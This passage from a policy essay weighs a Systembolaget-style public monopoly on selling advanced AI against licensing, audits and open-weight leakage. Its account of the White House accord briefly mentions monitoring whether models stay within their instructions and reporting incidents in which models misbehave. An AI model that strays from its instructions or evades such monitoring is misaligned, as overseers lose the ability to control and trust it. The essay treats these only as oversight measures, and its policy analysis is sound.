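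Lawyers disagree about whether Sweden could now ban these sales, mainly over how to read *Visnapuu*, a 2015 case about deliveries to Finland from another EU country. Butler takes the case as a sign that the EU Court has stopped using the lenient article on state monopolies. Jonas Malmberg, one of the judges in the Winefinder case, disagrees in a personal addendum to that ruling. He points out that the Court did apply the monopoly article to drinks that only Alko could sell. It used the stricter import rules for drinks that other Finnish companies could get a licence to sell. Malmberg's reading is more persuasive because it follows the Court's own distinction, and it gives Sweden more room to restrict foreign sellers than Butler's does.

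After the ruling, The Local quoted an internal ministry report that said clearer rules on distance trading were important for protecting the monopoly. A government inquiry has since proposed banning the commercial promotion of distance purchases. The Swedish Competition Authority wants further study of whether the ban would disadvantage Swedish producers relative to foreign ones.

Butler also notes that Systembolaget brought these lawsuits without waiting for prosecutors, and concludes that it was protecting its commercial interests. That is possible, but a company concerned only with health would also have had a reason to sue, because foreign online shops can run the promotions that Systembolaget avoids.

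### Farm sales and the legal basis of the monopoly

Sweden has allowed farm sales of alcohol since June 2025. The amounts are very small, but some lawyers and health experts fear that these sales weaken the legal case for the whole monopoly.

Butler made this argument before the reform. Only producers with a site in Sweden can sell from a Swedish farm, so the exception favours domestic drinks. Once other sellers can sell consumers strong drinks, Systembolaget no longer has an exclusive right, and the EU Court would have no reason to judge it under the article on state monopolies. The Court would apply the ordinary import rules instead, and Sweden would have to prove that the monopoly was necessary and proportionate to protect health. Butler thinks the Court might well decide against Sweden.

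The inquiry that proposed farm sales expected a milder result, in which Sweden would have to end the sales if the EU Court objected but could keep Systembolaget. This seems more likely, since ending farm sales would also end the discrimination. Finland's experience lends this some support. Finland has long let small producers of berry wines sell directly to visitors. The Commission told Finland that this broke EU law but did not take the country to court, and Alko kept its monopoly. But as Butler points out, berry wine is a niche product, whereas Swedish farms can also sell beer, grape wine and spirits.

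WHO's main concern about alcohol sales outside the Nordic monopolies is that they could undermine the monopolies' legal basis, though it considers that basis stable. It does not see farm sales as a significant threat to health, because the volumes are small. In late 2025, 2.3% of Swedish adults said they had bought alcohol from a farm in the past 30 days, and about three quarters of those buyers had also been to Systembolaget. CAN's *Buyers of alcohol through Swedish farm sales drink more* (2026) reports that farm buyers drank more than other alcohol consumers. Farm sales may not be the cause, since people who pay for a brewery tour probably already like beer more than most people do.

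Parliament tried to keep the exception small. A distillery may make no more than 75,000 litres of spirits a year, winemakers must use only their own grapes, and each visitor can take away at most 0.7 litres of spirits and three litres each of wine, strong beer and other fermented drinks. One distiller above the production limit has already gone to court, arguing that the limit discriminates against a few Swedish companies. In May 2026 another court struck down Stockholm's general restrictions on farm-sale hours, because the city may shorten hours only after considering each application individually.

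Governments may be tempted to make similar exceptions to an AI monopoly, such as letting small domestic companies sell directly to the public. Foreign developers would then have good grounds to complain of discrimination, and any company restricted by the exception's limits would have a reason to sue.

### Online sales to Finland

Finland has expanded grocery sales of alcohol since 2018 and now also allows home delivery. The government's proposal on distance selling would have required carriers to hold a delivery licence, including carriers used by foreign sellers. *Statement on the government's proposal to amend the Alcohol Act*, a submission from an opponent, argues that this would shut out foreign shops because international carriers use hundreds of subcontractors who rarely carry alcohol. According to the submission, the European Commission also considered the licence discriminatory.

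The submission estimates that Finns buy about 30 million litres of pure alcohol abroad a year, nearly as much as the 34.6 million sold in Finland. If so, Alko supplies only a fifth of what Finns drink and has little influence on public health. But these totals would mean that Finns over 15 drink more than 13 litres each, while the official estimate for 2024 is 8.3 litres. The higher figure is based partly on assumptions about how much of the ferry companies' income comes from alcohol and how much alcohol travellers bring home by car.

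The official estimate has weaknesses too. According to the submission, only about 60 people in a year of interviews said they had bought alcohol online in the previous two weeks, which is too few to give a precise figure for online sales. The official estimate is still a better basis for policy than one that needs so many assumptions, but Finland's unrecorded drinking could be much higher than the official figure.

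### Online gambling in Sweden, Finland and Norway

Online gambling is a closer comparison for AI than wine is, because foreign companies can sell it without shipping anything. Once gamblers could play on foreign websites, Sweden struggled to keep them with its legal companies. In 2019 it began licensing private companies to run online casinos and betting, so that it could at least regulate the sites people were using. Finland has decided to do the same, with private companies due to start in 2027.

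Norway has kept its gambling monopoly. It forbids banks to handle payments to foreign gambling companies, and since 2025 its regulator has been able to order internet providers to block those companies' websites. Determined gamblers can get around both measures, for example by using a payment service based abroad or changing their internet settings. But many people will not bother, and a monopoly meant to reduce average gambling can still work if some people use foreign sites.

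Estimates of how much gambling stays with legal companies may be unreliable, because foreign sites do not report their Norwegian or Finnish customers. Private gambling companies also benefit from high estimates of how much gambling a monopoly loses to foreign sites, and the monopoly benefits from low ones.

Gambling law is also a better guide than *Franzén* to how the EU would treat an AI monopoly. The EU Court upheld Systembolaget's monopoly under a treaty article on trade in goods, but companies mostly sell AI as an online service. The Court has accepted gambling monopolies only if they consistently try to limit gambling. In 2010 it ruled that German courts could reject a sports-betting monopoly because public operators were advertising lotteries heavily to increase their profits and the authorities were letting riskier games expand. A public AI seller that tried to increase its revenue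 could therefore lose its legal protection as well as its claim to be disinterested.

### AI from other suppliers

Premise 5 is much weaker for AI. A Swede who wants foreign wine must pay for transport and tax, but anyone with an internet connection can use a foreign AI service within minutes. An open-weight model is even harder to control, because anyone who downloads it can make perfect copies at almost no cost. Its developer cannot recall it if someone later discovers a dangerous use.

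The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are some months behind the best closed ones. *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, a Just Security article on Anthropic's Mythos, observes that Chinese companies have repeatedly matched American models within months. They do this partly by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Restricting access to the stronger model can slow this, but the article concludes that it "only buys time".

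How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on the task. An open-weight model may write ordinary programs nearly as well as a closed one but be much worse at breaking into a defended network. A monopoly would need to know how far behind the alternatives were in the ability it wanted to control. Anthropic's tests after the June 2026 order suggested that older, weaker models could already write the attack code that had alarmed officials.

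Leakage also matters differently for the two kinds of harm. With AI companions, as with alcohol, a seller that kept 88% of users could still do some good. Suppose 1,000 people use a public companion service and 50 of them talk to it for hours a day. The seller introduces a daily limit, and 120 people leave for a foreign app. If people leave at random, about six of the 50 heavy users go, and the limit helps the other 44. But if all 50 leave, the limit protects none of the people it was meant for. The Swedish alcohol surveys suggest that heavy users would be more likely than others to leave.

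Companion apps can hold on to customers in a way that a wine shop can't, because users who leave may lose a character they are attached to and years of conversation. That would discourage existing users from switching, but it would not stop new users from choosing a foreign app with fewer limits.

The share of customers who stay with the monopoly hardly matters for preventing misuse. If a freely available model is as good at attacking hospitals as the monopoly's, a monopoly that serves 99% of honest users gives hospitals almost no protection from an attacker who downloads the free model.

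### What a lead of a few months is worth

A monopoly over only the newest and most dangerous capabilities could still be useful while nobody else offers them. In computer security, defenders can use that time to repair flaws before attackers get a similar tool. Just Security reports that organisations often take weeks or months to install a repair after a software company releases it, so the benefit depends heavily on how long the lead lasts.

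Suppose a closed model is six months ahead of anything attackers can get. The seller takes one month to vet the defenders, who need two more to find the flaws and write repairs. That leaves three months for everyone to install the repairs before attackers catch up. If installation takes five months, some systems will be exposed for two. Each extra month of vetting leaves one month less for repairs. Schools and hospitals with old software may never be ready, because nobody makes repairs for it any more.

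A delay would probably achieve less against biological weapons than against cyberattacks. A model that finds a software flaw can often help fix it, and software companies can send the repair to millions of computers. Vaccines and protective equipment take much longer to develop and distribute. Just Security calls early access for defenders "uniquely effective" for cyber risks and says other dangers may need different measures.

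The case against such a monopoly is that people it turns away will use something worse. A security researcher whose application fails can run an open-weight model without monitoring, and nobody will notice if the researcher uses it for crime. Foreign companies would gain customers and money for further development. Excluding whole countries gives their governments a reason to catch up. Just Security expects restricted access to make Chinese companies try harder to keep pace, and says America's allies may build their own models or split their business between American and Chinese suppliers.

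How many buyers go elsewhere depends mainly on how broad the monopoly is. If it covers only capabilities that no other model has, people it refuses can't find an equal substitute, and most users never notice it. If it covers everyday chatbots, millions of people could switch to something nearly as good. A narrow monopoly is therefore much easier to defend, but it would have to give up control of each capability once comparable models were freely available, because keeping control longer would inconvenience honest customers without stopping attackers.

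People are less likely to look for another supplier if a careful seller stocks nearly everything they want, as Systembolaget does with its huge catalogue. A public AI seller that offered only old models, or made customers wait weeks for routine permission, would encourage them to buy elsewhere.

### Controls on chips and hosting

Downloading an open-weight model is cheap, but running a large one is expensive because it takes many specialised chips, which most people and small companies rent from hosting firms. A government could require those firms to check customers before letting them run certain models, or to refuse to run the most dangerous models. Either rule would restore a point of control that free downloads remove, and the government could apply it to private hosts without a retail monopoly.

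Hosting rules would work best against large models in their first months, because developers keep finding ways to fit similar abilities into smaller models that people can run on their own computers. A customer can also rent chips in a country with looser rules. A host may not know what its customers are running unless it inspects their work, which companies with trade secrets and people with private data would reasonably resist.

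Limits on chip exports could slow foreign developers and extend the lead, which would give defenders more time. Neither these limits nor Norwegian-style blocks on payments and websites would affect models that people have already downloaded, but the blocks could make a foreign companion app harder to use, especially one that charges a monthly fee.

Just Security argues that safeguards against dangerous capabilities will work only if they cover every model with those capabilities, including Chinese open models, and that this will take regulation and negotiation. A national retailer cannot achieve that coverage alone. Sweden can keep most drinkers buying from Systembolaget even though nearby Denmark has no alcohol monopoly, but once a developer releases a model freely in one country, people in every other country can get it.

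## How a public or non-profit seller of AI could be set up, and what could go wrong

Premise 6 is that a public or non-profit body could run the monopoly without creating worse dangers than the ones it removes. This is harder to achieve if premise 5 is true, because a bad seller can hurt customers more when they have fewer alternatives.

### Four designs

Plans for putting AI into public or charitable hands differ over which part of the business they would take from private companies.

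| Design | Who builds the models | Who sells them | Nearest equivalent in alcohol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public retailer | Private companies | One public body | Systembolaget |
| Public option | A public laboratory, alongside private ones | Public and private sellers in competition | Government liquor shops in British Columbia |
| State ownership | Companies that the state owns wholly or partly | The same companies | Gustav III's crown distilleries |
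| Non-profit gatekeeper | Private companies | Private companies, to customers the non-profit has approved | The ration book, if someone other than the shop had issued it |

The public retailer most closely resembles Systembolaget. Private developers would set their prices, the retailer would run the same tests on all their models, and nobody else could sell the capabilities on its list.

Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier favour a public option in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026). Governments would build and run their own models, and private companies would have to do at least as well to win customers. Their example is Apertus, a language model that researchers at Swiss universities built with licensed data on public supercomputers. They say it does not seriously compete with the newest American models on benchmarks, but they rate it far ahead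 of them on transparency and compliance with EU rules.

A public option could help someone who wants an AI companion that doesn't pressure them to keep talking, since a public laboratory has no commercial reason to train it to do so. It would not restrain attackers or people who prefer a more absorbing app, because they could use other products. Anyone can download Apertus, so its makers cannot vet its users. This matters little at the model's current ability, but if a public laboratory caught up with the leading companies, it would have to stop publishing its models or become a source of danger itself.

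State ownership can be partial or complete. Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the large AI companies. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes full nationalisation of OpenAI and Anthropic if investors give up on them. The government would run their research like a national laboratory and their computing like a water or electricity utility. Investors have not given up so far. Anthropic went public in November 2026 in the largest share offering on record. Full nationalisation would create a production monopoly, and the government would gain from higher sales unless Congress arranged the finances to prevent it.

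A non-profit gatekeeper would check customers and issue passes, but sell nothing itself. Private companies could supply restricted capabilities only to pass holders, so an attacker whom the gatekeeper refused could not try a second company. The companies would still want to sell as much as possible to pass holders, which would be a serious flaw for AI companions but would hardly matter for hacking tools.

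### One request for a restricted capability

Suppose that only a public retailer may sell access to AI models that can write working attack code, and that a three-person firm in Malmö wants to use one. The firm tests hospitals' computer systems by breaking into them with permission, and a hospital has hired it for two months.

The firm names the people who will use the model and sends proof of their identity, the hospital's signed consent and a list of the network addresses the firm may attack. It does not need the professional certificates that large firms collect. A new firm without a track record can start under supervision, with a reviewer reading its first sessions.

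One caseworker confirms the identities and calls the hospital on a number the applicant did not supply. Another, with a background in security, judges whether the job needs the restricted model or an ordinary one would do. They work from published criteria and have five working days. If they miss the deadline, the case goes to a manager and counts against the retailer in its yearly figures.

The retailer stocks models from several developers. Its testers have tried each model on the same set of known software flaws without knowing which developer made it, much as Systembolaget's tasters taste wine blind. The firm uses the published results to choose a model.

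Systembolaget's percentage mark-up would be a mistake here, because it brings in more money when customers use more. The AI retailer instead passes on the developer's price and adds a fixed fee of $600, which is what the check costs. At a price of $25 per million tokens, the bill would be:

| | 200 million tokens | 400 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's price | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Fixed fee for the check | $600 | $600 |
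| Total | $5,600 | $10,600 |
| What a 15 per cent mark-up would have earned the retailer | $750 | $1,500 |

Applicants pay the fee whether or not the retailer approves them, so it earns nothing extra by approving them. Applicants who win an appeal get the fee back. A fixed public budget covers the retailer's other costs.

The developer runs the model on its own computers, because giving the retailer a copy would give thieves a second place to steal it from. The firm logs in with a pass that has a number but no name. The developer stores what the firm wrote, while the retailer stores the names, the dates and the amount of use. Classifiers check the text for attacks on addresses outside the hospital's list. If they detect one, the developer suspends the pass, and two of the retailer's staff acting together may open that session. Otherwise the developer deletes the text after 30 days. This separation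 of records is imperfect, because attack code written for a particular hospital reveals a lot about its author.

If the retailer refuses the firm, it must give written reasons, and an outside board hears any appeal within ten days. The retailer does not appoint the board's members, and a court can review the board's decision. Since nobody appeals against an approval, the board also examines a random sample of approved customers.

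Staff earn fixed salaries, with no bonus for approvals, refusals or revenue. They may not own shares in AI companies, and they must wait a year before working for a supplier.

Since the retailer has no sales target, parliament needs another way to judge it. It could adapt the method inspectors use to test age checks in alcohol shops. Each year, outside testers would send in 100 applications from invented attackers and 100 from honest firms, and the retailer would have to do well on both. A retailer that refused everyone would score 100% on the first set and 0% on the second. The test would catch large failures better than gradual decline, because a retailer that stopped 95 of the 100 attackers could plausibly have a true success rate of 89% to 98%.

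Parliament could add the median waiting time, the share of refusals that the board overturned, and any attack that investigators later traced to a customer. None of these figures would measure how many attacks the check prevented, so the retailer would always find it hard to prove its worth.

Almost none of this procedure would make sense for an AI companion, because nobody should have to explain to an official why they are lonely. Instead, the retailer would test the apps before selling them and choose which to stock.

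### The state's share of the money

The $600 fee gives the retailer no reason to want heavier use, but the government that owns the retailer may have one. Gothenburg's spirits company had the same problem once the town came to rely on its surplus. AI could bring in far more money.

Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act in June 2026. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes a one-time tax, payable in shares, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. The fund could never sell the shares or use its money to bail the companies out. Each year Congress could spend 5 per cent of the fund's average value. This would start at more than $1,000 for every American, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. A seven-member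 commission would vote the shares and block decisions that hurt the public.

Sanders and Schneier object that shares would tie the public interest to company profits. The government would then have a reason to relax regulation, suppress competition and encourage AI use whether or not it was sensible.

The bill's arithmetic supports them. Paying out five per cent of a $7 trillion fund would take $350 billion a year. Since the fund could not sell shares, the money would have to come from dividends, as Bernie Sanders accepts. The other shareholders would receive as much as the fund, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year in total, and Sanders acknowledges that many of them make no profit. A commission that wanted to make the promised payments would have to push for profits, whatever its views on safety.

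Voters would feel less pressure. If a safety rule cut the value of the companies by 1 per cent, the fund would lose $70 billion, but each person's yearly payment would fall by only about $10. Many people would accept a cut of that size to make AI safer, if politicians put the choice to them plainly.

Sanders and Schneier also point to Norway, whose sovereign wealth fund owns shares in oil companies but does not seem to have made them greener. They think dependence on those companies has held the Norwegian government back from acting on climate change. This is good evidence that oil money affects policy, but weaker evidence that the fund's shares do. Norway earns far more from taxing its own oilfields and owning parts of them, so it would depend on oil even if the fund sold all those shares.

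They would rather tax the companies, for example on the energy their data centres use or the number of tokens they process. A token tax resembles an alcohol tax and would give the treasury the same interest in higher use. Unlike shares, it would also make heavy use more expensive. But a finance ministry that relied on the revenue might still hesitate to approve a daily limit on companion apps.

A public retailer would avoid much of this conflict if the state that owned it held no shares in its suppliers and did not tax AI more heavily than other services. The state would still have some interest in AI companies' success, because successful companies pay ordinary taxes and employ voters.

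### Developers would still want volume

When the Malmö firm doubles its use from 200 to 400 million tokens, the retailer earns nothing extra but the developer receives another $5,000. Developers would therefore keep designing models to increase use, and would lobby the retailer to approve more customers.

The retailer could pay each developer a fixed yearly fee for supplying a model, plus the measured cost of computing, so that the developer would not profit from extra use. This would matter most for AI companions. But developers would compete for the yearly contracts, and if the retailer awarded these by popularity, they would again have a reason to make their products absorbing.

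Setting the sum would also be difficult. Systembolaget can let suppliers name their prices because it has so many that it could do without almost any of them. An AI retailer might have three or four suppliers, and only one for the most advanced capability. That developer could ask an enormous price, or keep the capability for itself and sell only the products it makes with it. A law could require developers to supply the retailer at a regulated price, but the state would then be regulating developers closely anyway, so there would be less reason to set up a retailer.

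A retailer in a small country would also depend on foreign governments for its supply. When the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop serving foreigners in June 2026, a Swedish AI retailer would have lost access to the affected models within hours.

### Favouritism, punishment and surveillance

A government that owns the only legal seller can help its allies and work against its critics without passing a law. It could approve a friendly company's application in a day while leaving a critical newspaper's in a queue. It could also refuse to stock models from a developer it disliked, or look up what an opposition party had asked the AI.

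Two months after the US Commerce Department issued its list of approved users without explanation, smaller AI companies were unhappy that the government would not publish its rules for the most advanced models (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). Companies that cannot read the rules cannot show that officials applied them unfairly.

Relations between the government and individual developers can also be hostile. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) calls Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a bogeyman of President Trump's movement. If the United States had a public AI retailer, the president's appointees would decide whether to stock Anthropic's models.

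Keeping politicians out of individual cases would help. Sweden's constitution forbids ministers to tell a government agency how to decide a case about a particular person or firm. This rule covers agencies, and Systembolaget is a company, so an AI retailer that ruled on people's applications would be better set up as an agency. Bernie Sanders's bill contains a weaker safeguard. The president must pick the commission's members from a bipartisan list that Congress supplies, and the Senate must confirm them.

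Blind testing, published criteria and an outside appeal board would make favouritism easier to detect. These safeguards would work only as long as the government obeyed its courts. A new government could also change the rules, and it would inherit a list of everyone who had applied for sensitive capabilities.

Buying AI from a private company already carries privacy risks. AI companies keep users' conversations, governments can demand them with a court order, and Character.AI's chat records went up for sale when the company failed. If a state retailer held the conversations itself, the government would no longer need a court order to get them. It would need one again if the developer kept the text and the retailer kept the names, because police would have to go to both. A government determined to spy on its citizens could still force both to cooperate, as it can force private companies today.

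### Whether a public body could keep up

Schneier and Sanders would put the staff of nationalised AI laboratories on civil service pay and let anyone dissatisfied leave. This could cripple a laboratory, because private companies would hire its best researchers within weeks. Schneier and Sanders cite the American national laboratories as evidence that public research can lead the world, and also point to public AI laboratories in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore. Judging by Switzerland's Apertus, a public team can build a respectable model, but not yet a leading one.

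A retailer needs fewer rare skills. It has to verify identities, understand what security firms and biologists do, and run tests that others have designed. It would still compete for security experts with companies that pay several times as much, and would probably have to pay a few dozen of them more than the normal public pay scale allows.

Speed is the harder problem. According to Schneier and Sanders, a leading model loses its value within months, when a newer one appears. A retailer that took six months to test each model would mostly sell old ones. It could instead approve a new version provisionally for customers it had already vetted, and test it fully before admitting anyone else. Defenders would get the model quickly, but the retailer would be trusting them with a model it did not yet understand.

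Fear of blame could slow the retailer further. It would have more reason to act quickly if its waiting times were published and its performance was judged as much on them as on the number of attackers it caught.

### One gate

Critics of government control over AI see the concentration of power as a danger in itself. *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market think tank, argues that when a government is regulator, customer, shareholder and military partner at once, little difference remains between public and private decisions. It presents AI that serves political power as a greater danger than AI that escapes human control.

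Sanders and Schneier fear almost the opposite, that companies will steer a government that owns their shares. Both could happen in the same country, at different times or over different questions. A retailer that owned no shares in the companies would reduce their influence over the government, but it would not address the Institute's complaint, because the state would still have the power to say no.

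With only one seller, a single mistaken refusal also shuts an honest applicant out completely. Suppose each check wrongly refuses 2% of honest applicants. One seller would shut out 2,000 of every 100,000, while two sellers whose mistakes are independent would shut out only 40. But a second seller also almost doubles an attacker's chance of getting in. If a single seller had an appeal board that corrected four out of five wrong refusals, the 2,000 would fall to 400, still ten times as many as with two sellers.

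A short list of restricted capabilities protects people better than any appeal. If the retailer controls only tools for attacking computer networks and a few dangerous biological abilities, a person it refuses can still write, study and program with AI from someone else. Parliament could also set in law when a capability leaves the list, because a retailer would otherwise tend to keep its powers long after they stopped protecting anyone.

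### What happened to OpenAI's non-profit

A charity would be less tempted than a government to reward allies, but it might not stay charitable. OpenAI is the obvious example, although people often describe what happened there imprecisely.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware non-profit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm under the non-profit's control. It capped investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, compared with the 5 per cent a year that Gothenburg's shareholders got.

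OpenAI then proposed to end the non-profit's oversight of the business. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review in October 2024, and OpenAI dropped this part of the plan after she and California's attorney general intervened. OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025, removing the cap on returns and making the business a public benefit corporation. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it.

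The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the Foundation can halt the release of a model. OpenAI's restructuring thus gave investors the prospect of unlimited returns but left the charity in legal control.

Whether that control means much is disputed. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that it was "illusory", because the non-profit had never been seen to impose its values on the business. The non-profit's board did dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but took him back within days after most of the staff threatened to leave, which suggests that formal control can be weak in practice. Not For Private Gain, another group of critics, counts 20 concessions won by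 the two attorneys general in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). The group still considers the result contrary to the charity's mission, but much better than the first plan.

The Foundation also has a very large stake in sales. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, presents this as a benefit in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), because the more the company succeeds, the more the Foundation will have for good causes. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts the Foundation's shares at $140.2 billion at the end of 2025, its rights to further shares at $26.8 billion, and its grants that year at about $41 million. A 1 per cent rise in the share price would have added $1.4 billion to its wealth, about 34 times its grants for the year. The Swedish towns that built libraries with spirits profits had the same conflict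 of interest on a much smaller scale.

The OpenAI Foundation could sell its entire 26 per cent stake in OpenAI and still choose the board, because its control comes from a separate special share, as the campaigner Catherine Bracy explains in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026). Bracy warns investors about this risk, but a Foundation that sold its stake and spread the money across other industries would be much closer to disinterested management than it is today.

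Bracy also notes that OpenAI's articles do not define "safety and security decisions". A decision to stop a model helping with weapons would surely count, but a decision to make ChatGPT slightly less flattering, and lose some subscribers as a result, might not. In that case, the directors could weigh the shareholders' interests.

In May 2026 a jury rejected Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change of course (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The public officials had achieved more than Musk, and according to Bracy, California was still investigating OpenAI that July. A non-profit gatekeeper for AI would need a similar outside overseer with the power to block changes to its charter. It would probably be less tempted to make such changes than OpenAI, which needed billions of dollars to train models. An office that checks passports and consent forms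 can cover its costs with fees and a modest grant.

### Private sellers under outside audit

A government could leave the sale of AI to private companies and have someone check how they behave. The United States has begun with a voluntary version. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which later official statements list under SpaceX. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI.

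*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of oversight. Each company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do, including risks from hacking, biology and chemistry, and whether the models stay within their instructions. An internal team checks the controls, an outside auditor assesses them, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

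The companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for the controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have the board committee meet by the January deadline, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

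Trump called the accord morally binding and told the companies to police themselves. Amodei, who signed it, told reporters it was only "a start". Then in October, the government's AI task force told the companies to report incidents in which models misbehave (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But each company still picks and pays its own auditor, so auditors who want to keep their clients have a reason to be lenient.

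The accord's controls also differ from those of a public seller. They cover how models behave and what they can do, including during training, when a retailer would have no role. The accord sets no criteria for choosing customers and does not address how many hours people spend with AI companions.

A fair comparison has to include what a parliament could require by law, since the accord itself leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into legislation. The second and third columns here describe possible designs:

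| | White House accord | Strict licensing law | Public retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The company | A regulator, which charges the companies for it | The state's audit office |
| Who approves customers for restricted capabilities | The company | The company, under published rules and a shared register of refusals | The retailer |
| Whether the seller profits from extra use | Yes | Yes | No |
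| Whether the developer does | Yes | Yes | Only if the retailer pays by use |
| Controls during training | Yes | Yes | No |
| What happens when the seller breaks the rules | Nothing in law | Fines or loss of the licence | A court overturns the decision, or parliament replaces the management |

A strict licensing law would achieve most of what a public retailer of AI could, as strict licences probably would for alcohol. The law would also cover how AI is developed, and it would leave decisions about access to several companies, so no single official could deny a person access.

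### When a public seller would do better

A licence works when officials can specify what a seller must do and check that it did it. That is hard for companion apps, whose makers can invent new tactics that the rules don't cover, and for vetting customers, because officials can rarely prove that a company approved a doubtful customer because it needed the money. A public seller has an advantage where decisions depend so heavily on judgement that the seller's motives determine the outcome, and where bad decisions mainly harm other people.

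A public or non-profit seller of AI would have a worthwhile advantage only if it had no financial reason to sell more. It would need a fixed budget, an owner without shares in the suppliers, and contracts that do not reward developers for extra use. If any of these were missing, the public would get a monopoly with a financial reason to sell more and fewer competitors to restrain it than private companies have.

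The courts would also have to be willing to rule against the government, and the government would have to obey their rulings. Judging by its record in the summer of 2026, the United States would not have met this condition. In a country where ministers choose the approved customers in private, several competing companies under weak rules may be safer than a single public office that appears careful.

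The retailer would also have to be quick enough to serve defenders while the capabilities it sells were still scarce. A government can test this cheaply before creating a monopoly by opening a public office that vets customers for restricted capabilities. It could let private companies rely on the office's decisions and send the office the 200 test applications every year. If the office turned out to be slower or easier to fool than Anthropic's and OpenAI's own checks, there would be no case for letting it sell the capabilities too.
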